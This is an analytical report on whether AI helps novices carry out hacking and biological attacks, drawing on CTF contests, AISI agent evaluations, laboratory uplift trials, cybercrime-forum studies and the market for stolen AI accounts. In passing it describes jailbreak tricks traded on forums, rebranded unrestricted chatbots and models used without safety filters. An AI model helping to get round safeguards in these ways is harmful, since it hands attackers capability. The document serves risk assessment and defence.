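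The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Its run took about four hours of the 24-hour contest and cost under $100. The same agent scored 4,300 with Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, which was enough for fifth place. With the much weaker Haiku 3.5, it scored 1,100. Letting a model act by itself made a large difference only when the model was good enough.

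The same models that participants used for advice during the trial therefore probably already had some of the ability that RAND found in April 2026. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the challenges were different and the agents had up to three attempts at each one.

The contest's chat logs suggest why people got less out of the models. Most contestants had said beforehand they would work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. They then ran the commands the AI suggested, rejecting fewer than 1%, and reported the results, typically within 23 seconds. An agent can run commands and use the results without a person relaying them.

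Skilled contestants contributed more, such as a theory about the weakness or the one relevant error message. Beginners often pursued a wrong idea for a long time. Some kept asking for the whole solution, hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. This worked about 13% of the time, half as often as novices' requests in general. People with little AI experience accounted for 91% of the errors caused by safeguards, so some of the refusals in RAND's trial may have depended on how participants worded their questions.

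Experience with AI seemed to make up for missing hacking knowledge. Among contestants who knew little about hacking but had a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the successful "beginners" had practised this kind of task. The result is therefore weaker evidence about complete newcomers than it first appears.

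### Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest

Large contests have more participants than trials, but the players choose whether to use AI. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. The company's report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 teams of people working without them.

| Teams compared | Challenges solved, AI teams relative to human teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human teams |
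|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.8 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Elite teams gained the most speed from AI but had the smallest advantage in challenges solved. If the same pattern held for crime, AI would let experts attempt more attacks in the same time and help novices succeed at attacks they couldn't carry out before.

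The evidence for both trends is weaker than it looks. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, so AI had little room to increase the number solved by the top teams. If "top 5%" means the top 5% of each group, the fourfold gain in speed is based on about six AI teams.

The figure of 3.2 also depends on Hack The Box's choice to average the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, while on another the rates are 3% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. In the actual results, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

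More than half of the human teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Some of those human teams may have looked at one challenge and left, while teams that set up an agent were probably more committed. Because the teams chose whether to use AI, this comparison can't separate the effect of the agent from differences between the people.

Reports of the contest also disagree about whether AI slowed weaker teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got trapped in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says AI teams were marginally slower on average across all skill levels, while Hack The Box's report puts them 43% ahead. Hack The Box used medians, which a few very slow teams don't affect. If the other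 reports used means, that could explain the conflict.

"Hinders rookies" is too strong, because the times include only teams that solved a challenge. If AI helps a weak team slowly solve a challenge it would otherwise have failed, that team lowers the AI teams' average speed.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, including training in using AI agents, and its report recommends that companies invest in such training. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about claims that only skilled staff can use AI well, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

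A later contest shows how strong the self-selection can be. At Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Only 54 teams in the whole contest had one, and 33 of those finished in the top 100. The agents' accounts earned 4.6% of all points, so they can't have been the main reason for these teams' success. Strong teams seem to have adopted agents sooner, which is some evidence that the most skilled people adopt AI first and others lag behind, even if AI would have helped weaker teams more.

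### CyLab's record of beginners

Beginners' results changed abruptly in picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs mainly for students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of its records in *Skill or Shortcut?*. The 2026 contest alone had 14,286 participants, who solved challenges 116,127 times in ten days.

| | Earlier contests | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average solve rate for hard challenges | 5–7% | Above 18% |
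| Active first-time participants who solved at least one hard challenge | 20–26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024 | Nearly half |
| Active first-time participants who solved three or more | 6% in 2021 | Nearly a quarter |
| American school teams that solved at least one | About a fifth in 2025 | Half |
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |

Students had access to chatbots before the 2023 contest, but the solve rate for hard challenges stayed within its usual range until 2025 and then roughly tripled in one year. This timing is consistent with RAND's two studies, in which people using 2025 chatbots struggled and an agent in 2026 did not.

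But CyLab didn't observe who was using AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer it by ruling out other causes. The challenges were no easier, in the organisers' judgement. Leaked answers usually cause a late burst of solutions from lower-ranked players, whereas in 2026 the fast solutions came as soon as the contest opened. For hard challenges, the median time to the first solution fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five in 2026.

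They are less convincing when they dismiss the possibility that 2026 attracted more talented newcomers. They argue that returning players should then have improved as well, but the share who rose in the rankings on their second attempt dropped from 84% before AI tools were widespread to 41% afterwards. But rankings are relative, so a returning player can improve and still rank lower if the newcomers are stronger, for whatever reason.

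Talent alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden jump across so many groups. AI is probably the main cause, as Kearns and colleagues conclude, though the size of its effect is uncertain. "First-time" participants are those with new accounts, so a few may have been experienced hackers.

The record shows the gap between beginners and strong players narrowing, but the contest can no longer measure by how much, because all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge and finished with identical scores. Those scores would have been the same even if AI had also doubled what the best teams could do.

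### From apprentice-level to expert-level tasks

AISI tests what models can do without a human partner, and it ranks tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten. In late 2023, models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By 2025, the best models averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

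AISI also measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete this reliably was doubling every eight months, or almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months, reported by The Decoder, is between the two. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that two models released soon after the February estimate, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

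The exact rate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer and had timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks. It also limited how much text a model could process per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a meaningful task length. With the limit, AISI can compare models over time, but its results understate what an attacker could do by letting a model process more text.

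A model that can do only apprentice-level work saves an expert some time, but it could give a novice a new ability. On harder attacks, where experts can do the steps that a model can't, novices should catch up only once a model can carry out the whole attack. RAND's results fit this account, although the trial included too few skilled people to test the part about experts.

AISI's simulated networks are closer to a complete attack than single tasks are. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten attempts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest network by 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and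 GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What passive targets leave out

An agent that succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. On a test network, a failed attempt wastes only time and money. On a defended network, the first failure may alert someone who disconnects the machine or changes the passwords, which may prevent a second attempt. Experts know how to avoid detection, so a test that ignores whether attackers are detected could make novices with agents look more like experts than they are.

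The trials also leave out some of the work of a real attack. The company network and Cooling Tower both started with the attacker already inside. A CTF player knows that the target has a weakness and that a particular string proves success, whereas a real intruder may spend days on a system with nothing worth stealing.

CTFs also tell players when they are wrong. During the 2026 picoCTF contest, some participants' agents found websites that claimed to list the answers, copied false ones and submitted them without anyone checking. Several people appealed to CyLab against their disqualification or asked it to get the websites removed. Kearns and colleagues treat these cases as preliminary because they come from a few logs and from what participants chose to report. But the cases illustrate a weakness that defenders could exploit. If a company planted false passwords on its network, a novice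 might not realise that the agent had used one.

Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be helping defenders, which no test of attack alone can measure. They still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. The retest supports this claim better than the broader claim that novices can break into any company. A small firm that hasn't installed updates for a year may also have nobody watching its network, so a passive test target is a fairly realistic stand-in for it.

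AISI is adding active defences to its tests. Such tests are more expensive to build, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that beats a part-time administrator could fail against a bank's security team.

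## Biology trials with novices

Some of the largest and longest trials of AI help for novices have been in biology, because governments and AI developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested novices both on written questions and in laboratories, so they can measure knowledge and practical skill separately, whereas a hacking exercise usually tests both at once.

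### Written answers and written plans

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background and answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and typically each did one longer computer task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could consult several leading models of 2025.

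With AI, accuracy was about three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
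|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular biology | – | 25% | 33% |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result shows that AI can substitute for some of an expert's knowledge. It does not show that novices match experts who have the same AI.

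The models often did better alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, almost twice the score of novices using AI. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%.

A better answer from a model doesn't always lead to a better plan from a novice. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write hypothetical attack plans, 139 of them in biology. Some used a pre-release model, some used only public tools, and some used the model to revise a plan they had already written. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. In biology, they found no "material" uplift, even though they rated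 the instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted plans.

A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are only expert opinions about what would work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the practical work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025, giving 153 people 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, though half were from biological fields. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models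 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five did so using only the internet, and four did so with AI.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
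| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The forecasters overestimated the chances of novices both with and without AI, but especially those with AI.

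A difference of one person is not evidence that AI made things worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to the formula used earlier for hacking trials.

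AI did seem to help with intermediate work. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The best guess is therefore a modest gain, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not help at all.

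The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The steps within a task come in sequence, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. RAND's hacking trial had a similar pattern, with AI helping novices most at the beginning.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States also found weak evidence of a benefit from AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees two attempts at a three-day task. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about half the time. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and a laboratory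 test confirmed the product for three of the four and two of the three. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

AISI's results look more dramatic than Active Site's but don't necessarily conflict with them. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, but writing a plan is a different task from carrying it out. AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. However, five of Active Site's novices succeeded without any AI, so to measure uplift, researchers need to know how many would have succeeded anyway.

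### Why test scores ran ahead of practice

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that employs one of the trial's senior researchers. In the trial that summer, novices with access to o3 completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it. Anyone who used the test score to date when novices became capable would have been too early, though nobody yet knows by how much.

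A lack of manual skill is probably part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show technique in a way that text can't. But more than half of the internet group managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires manual skill.

The models were least reliable when participants had to work out which materials they needed for the molecular cloning task, a job closer to desk work than lab work. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and concluded that both bad advice and missing hands-on knowledge were barriers.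 They also found that a 2026 model gave correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had not.

These explanations imply different lags. Better models can fix bad advice in a few months, without novices having to learn anything new, but a lack of manual skill remains a barrier until novices practice or a machine does the work for them. The reanalysis compared only the advice, so it can't show how many more novices would finish with a 2026 model.

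None of these laboratory trials included experts, so they can't measure the lag directly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but they could check this for only one task, and all their participants were novices. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though experts are harder to recruit and their success at original research is harder to define.

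### How far the comparison with hacking holds

In the laboratory trials, AI could only give advice, so a person had to do the work by hand, and a mistake could set them back days. A hacking agent does the work itself and can retry within seconds. The biology results are therefore a reasonable guide to what novices can do with a chatbot, but a poor guide to what they can do with an agent, as the contrast between RAND's two hacking studies suggests.

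Zhang and colleagues' results already hinted at this. The model scored 49% alone but 25% with a novice, so novices would have done better to copy its answers. An agent similarly lets a novice hand over a whole hacking exercise, whereas participants in Active Site's laboratory had to do the physical work themselves.

The key distinction is between digital and physical work, and biology includes both. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on practical, software-based biology tasks, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. The agents matched or exceeded the human experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that increasingly do design work by themselves, while people still do the experiments.

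Working scientists see the same divide. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory. Automation may eventually change that. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock. As the title suggests, skilled people still have to step in, and a novice is unlikely to have access to such a laboratory.

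Hacking should have some of the same gap between test results and real-world performance, because exercises without defenders leave out part of a real intrusion, much as a virology test leaves out laboratory work. But a hacker's agent can practise thousands of times on realistic copies of a network, so the gap probably won't last as long as in biology.

### What uplift studies get wrong

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had all worked on uplift studies, most often in biology. Many of the problems the practitioners described apply equally to hacking trials.

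Trials take so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. METR counted four new frontier models released during Active Site's trial, and the paper came out six months after the trial ended. By then, open-weight models may have caught up with the ones tested. Models can also change without notice. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model refused many more requests after an update. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. This would make the results easier to interpret, but they would still be out of date.

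METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's cost figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). METR thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. It also notes that the plan only works if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once they have released the weights.

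Volunteers may also lack an attacker's motivation. A student paid by the hour can quit a task that a criminal expecting a large ransom might pursue for months. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Researchers could pay people more for succeeding, but that would give the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI. Practitioners recommend supplying restricted computers, keeping the groups apart and letting people admit to cheating without a penalty. Active Site blocked AI tools on its computers, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding these four from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

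Many participants don't get the most out of a model. In the same trial, everyone had four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which might have helped them diagnose problems. Using AI more may not help, since heavier users were no more successful at the cell culture task. Practitioners suggest measuring people's skill with AI beforehand, balancing it between the groups and offering better training. One of them pointed out that studies often measure how well people use AI now, but safety depends on how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. The improvement could be large for novices, who have the most to learn.

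The choice of comparison group can change what a result means. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that novices using Beam, a new model from the AI developer Reflection, scored lower on a written planning exercise than novices using Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. This small trial suggests that releasing Beam would add little to the existing risk, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone, because it had no internet-only group.

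The reading material given to participants can also affect the results. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the key research paper, and the novices with AI did no better than those without it (53% versus 58%). The researchers think providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped, although refusals and a missing instruction also affected the task. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what AI is replacing and agree on standard comparison groups.

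The tasks only approximate an attack. Active Site probably made success easier by splitting the work into separate tasks and supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a trial usually follows one route, so finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift on another. The practitioners want shared libraries of tasks, scores for partial progress, and agreement before a trial about what its results would mean. Outsiders also can't check every study. Three of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons, though researchers could still share the details of such studies with a restricted audience.

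Romero-Severson and colleagues propose dividing a task into segments, each of which people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. A hacking trial could do this by starting some novices inside a test network, so that researchers learn how hard the later steps are even if few novices manage to break in.

Practitioners also suggest piloting a study on AI agents before recruiting people, to find badly designed tasks cheaply. In biology, agents can pilot only the digital work. A pilot of a hacking study would also show how much of the task a novice could hand over to an agent.

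## What criminal forums and markets show

Criminals use AI only when they expect to benefit, unlike volunteers in a trial, who use it because researchers ask them to. Many criminals discuss their tools on forums that anyone can join, where they also buy and sell access to AI models. Researchers can read these forums to learn what criminals have tried and what went wrong, but they can seldom check whether an attack succeeded.

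### The CrimeBB study

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied these discussions using CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing software in plain language and letting AI write it). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers then read 3,203 of these threads and sorted what they found into themes.

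They drew 300 threads at random and another 300 from across the range of topics. A language model picked the remaining 2,603 by looking for discussions of AI coding and hacking. About 80% of its picks were relevant, but it was almost always wrong about finer distinctions, such as whether AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier, so the researchers ignored those labels. They warn that the model's picks alone would have been misleading, because it favoured long discussions of coding over more common uses of AI. The study therefore can't measure what share of members AI helped. Its main conclusions are based on the judgement of people who read many posts.

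Members were very interested in AI, but most found it little help for hacking. Those who benefited could usually program already. They used chatbots much as they had used search engines, to fix errors and write routine code, often for legal jobs or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware.

AI was more useful for disguise and for producing content in bulk. Platforms catch spam and fake accounts partly by looking for repeated patterns, and a language model can word every message differently. Members used AI to run social media bots, romance scams and websites that exist only to collect advertising money. They had been evading the platforms' detection for years, so AI added to a skill they already had. Even with AI, the schemes often made only a few hundred dollars a week. One member guessed that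 if 5,000 people copied a scheme involving an AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail.

### What beginners lacked besides code

Beginners on these forums could already get working attack scripts, often for free, so AI-written code helped them only if it was better than scripts that others had tested. It usually wasn't, because beginners couldn't tell which part was broken or explain the problem well enough for the model to fix it.

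Writing code is a small part of most cybercrime. Criminals also have to find customers, keep servers running, avoid bans and turn the proceeds into spendable money. The University of Strathclyde, where one of the researchers works, says many forum members lack the specialist skills, time or resources to turn AI into a new criminal capability. Many newcomers also come to the forums for company and status. They want to learn hacking from other hackers and gain a reputation, which a chatbot can't give them.

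Safeguards also hindered members. From late 2024, they complained that tricks for getting around a chatbot's refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to models they could download, but these were slower and much weaker. These obstacles help explain why beginners struggled in 2025, but they are a weaker explanation after August 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

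These findings seem to conflict with RAND's first hacking trial, in which novices appeared to gain more from AI than technical participants did. However, RAND gave its novices a target, a series of questions and a way to check each answer. A beginner on a forum has to choose the target and judge the results alone. That is closer to the situation of the Kenyan business owners, where AI helped only those who were already doing well.

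### The update to July 2026

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026.

| | Original study | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Threads about AI since November 2022 | 97,895 | 175,290 |
| Threads read closely | 3,203 | 575 |
| Of those, picked by a language model | 2,603 (81%) | 548 (95%) |

The number of threads grew about four times as fast in those seven months as in the three years before. A surge of interest could explain this, but CrimeBB may also have added forums or older posts.

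From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. They still used it mostly to write ordinary software that supported a criminal business, rather than for attacks. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Members who discussed AI agents mainly talked about using them for dull administrative work and running bots.

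Because the language model picked nearly all the threads in the update, the researchers may have overestimated how common AI coding had become. But the same bias makes the lack of success stories more convincing, since the model was used to find the kind of discussion where they should have appeared.

The study's timing is a bigger limitation. Capable agents existed during the last months of the data, since RAND had shown by April that an agent could do a novice's hacking exercises. But the data end before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights and before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC says began in September, so the study can't show whether beginners did better once they could download a strong model and a free framework to run it.

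The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summed up the researchers' message to industry as "don't panic yet". The university published this before a workshop in June 2026, so it can't have drawn on the full update, which also advises against panic. That advice was reasonable for the forums of early 2026, but it is not evidence about the following autumn.

### What open forums miss

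Open forums are useful for studying novices because beginners are over-represented there. They ask basic questions in public, and their failures are visible, whereas a security company mostly sees attacks that got far enough to be noticed. Forum members also have no reason to please a researcher.

Capable groups are much harder to study this way because they meet in private, and it took leaks and police seizures to expose Conti and LockBit. If experts adopt a tool in secret and researchers first hear of it months later on an open forum, they will date the experts' first use too late, and the lag between expert and novice use will look shorter than it was.

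What people say on forums and markets is also an unreliable guide to results. Sellers exaggerate, people misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and someone with a profitable method has good reason not to share it. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that real gains would still have left traces, because forum members have usually turned useful innovations into tools, services and tutorials for sale. They found no serious market of that kind for AI-based hacking.

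This argument is good for products such as exploit kits, which somebody has to build and sell, but less convincing for general-purpose agents. In one of the study's examples, when members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, so no market for such bots developed. Likewise, a novice whose agent can carry out a whole attack doesn't need to buy a tutorial or ask strangers for help. Silence on the forums was fairly good evidence that novices weren't succeeding with chatbots, but it will be weaker evidence as agents improve.

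Some of the conversation may also have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. Forum members complained of falling traffic, which they blamed partly on Google's AI summaries. Someone who had never considered cybercrime until an agent made it easy might not visit a hacking forum.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

In 2023, sellers began advertising chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime, and WormGPT became the best known. The press and security companies gave these products a lot of attention, but most people on the forums were asking for free access or speculating about how AI might affect hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners used the chatbots successfully.

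Many of these services were existing models under a new name. Hughes and colleagues describe a study from that year in which Zilong Lin's team traced 212 of them to only eight underlying systems. People who said they had developed one much-publicised chatbot later admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. They had built it on GPT-J, a free model, and said anyone could do as well or better with a well-known trick.

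Some of the products worked, and Lin's team got phishing emails and basic malicious code out of them. The resale also continued after 2023. In February 2026, Google reported that a newer service, Xanthorox, claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones. Rapid7 describes the criminal AI market of 2026 as a mixture of useful services, overpriced copies of public models and short-lived or deceptive offers. None of these sources estimates how much of the market was outright fraud.

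Criminal chatbots were a poor substitute for exploit kits as a way of packaging attack skills. A chatbot might answer questions that ChatGPT refused, but the buyer still needed to know what to ask and how to use the answer. The chatbots' failure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly novices would adopt an agent that carries out the attack itself.

### Prices of stolen AI accounts

Interest in AI models made for criminals faded after early 2024, but the trade in accounts for mainstream models kept growing. Buyers usually use these accounts at someone else's expense. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90%. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, gives a maximum of 97%, which would cut the price of a $200 monthly subscription to $6.

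Much of the supply comes from malware that steals saved logins. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports that the security company Okta examined one collection of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked, though not all were for AI services. Other sellers exploit sign-up bonuses and credits for start-ups instead of stealing logins, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. One such service, Poison Claude, had almost 900 active users.

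In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) highlighted the price of these accounts, which were for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Average prices had more than doubled during the year, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

A price can rise because more criminals want AI or because less of it is for sale. An invented example shows how to tell the difference.

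| | Price per account | Accounts sold each week |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | 1,000 |
| After more buyers arrive | $22 | 1,500 |
| After accounts become scarce | $22 | 600 |

The price is the same in the last two rows, so only the number sold distinguishes them. Supply could shrink if AI companies banned stolen accounts faster or gave away fewer free credits.

The average price could double without any product becoming more expensive. If 10% of accounts sell for $100 and the rest for $10, the average is $19. If the $100 accounts grow to 35% of sales, the average rises to $41.50. Sellers may also be offering more for the money. According to IT之家, some now replace banned accounts for free, and an account with that guarantee should cost more than one without it.

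The available sales figures suggest that demand grew. The security company Kasada reported that the criminal marketplaces it monitors went from selling six paid AI accounts a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply was "essentially flat". The exact figures are hard to believe. At that rate, sellers would have sold about 350,000 accounts in three months, so a flat supply would mean they had previously held a huge stock that almost nobody bought. A few bulk sales or a change in what Kasada could observe might explain part of the jump. But an increase is consistent with Claude's growing popularity on the forums in the same period. Thieves were also widening their search to the settings files of coding tools, which should have increased supply and pushed prices down, so growing demand is the more likely main cause.

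The new buyers were not necessarily novices. Some may want accounts to copy a commercial model by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that such campaigns against Google used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts. Other buyers may just want cheap AI. David (2026) warns ordinary consumers in *LLMjacking* about offers such as Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and, Google believes, runs on stolen keys.

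Discounts on stolen accounts matter most to heavy users. RAND's agent cost less than $20 to run at full price, so a novice planning a few attacks would save little by using a stolen account, though it might still help hide their identity. A stolen account also has the model's usual safeguards. Investigators could learn more about buyers from their prompts than from the prices they pay.

Criminals also sell access to company networks, and the average price has fallen by 69% to $439, according to figures from the security company Flashpoint reported in SiliconANGLE, which attributes the fall to automated tools for breaking in. Weaker demand could also lower the price, since total ransom payments fell by about 8% and only 28% of victims paid. But the number of known ransomware victims rose by 45% in a year, so attackers still wanted access to networks. More supply is the likelier explanation,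 though experts using automation could have provided it without novices.

Cheap access could still help novices who buy it. Access to a single network used to cost roughly $1,400, more than the $1,000 budget at the bottom of RAND's scale, and now costs less than half that budget. The buyer would still need the skill to move through the network once inside.

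## Attackers found using AI, 2025 to mid-2026

Forum posts rarely show whether an attack worked. Investigators learn more when they find an attacker's server or read the attacker's conversations with an AI model, because they can compare what the attacker achieved with what he or she seemed to understand. Security companies, AI developers and police described several such cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

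### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. These devices are firewalls made by Fortinet that guard the edge of an organisation's network, and many also let staff connect from outside. The fullest account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon's investigators came across the attacker's server during routine work.

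They saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in FortiGate's software. The devices had login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker could search for them automatically and try common passwords. Each device's settings contained more passwords and details of the network behind it.

The attacker used these to enter some of the internal networks, and copied the complete database of login credentials at several organisations. They also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable so that victims can't restore their files. AWS suspects the attacker, a Russian speaker who may have had a few partners, wanted money. But it reports no ransomware and no payments, so the campaign may have ended before the attacker made any.

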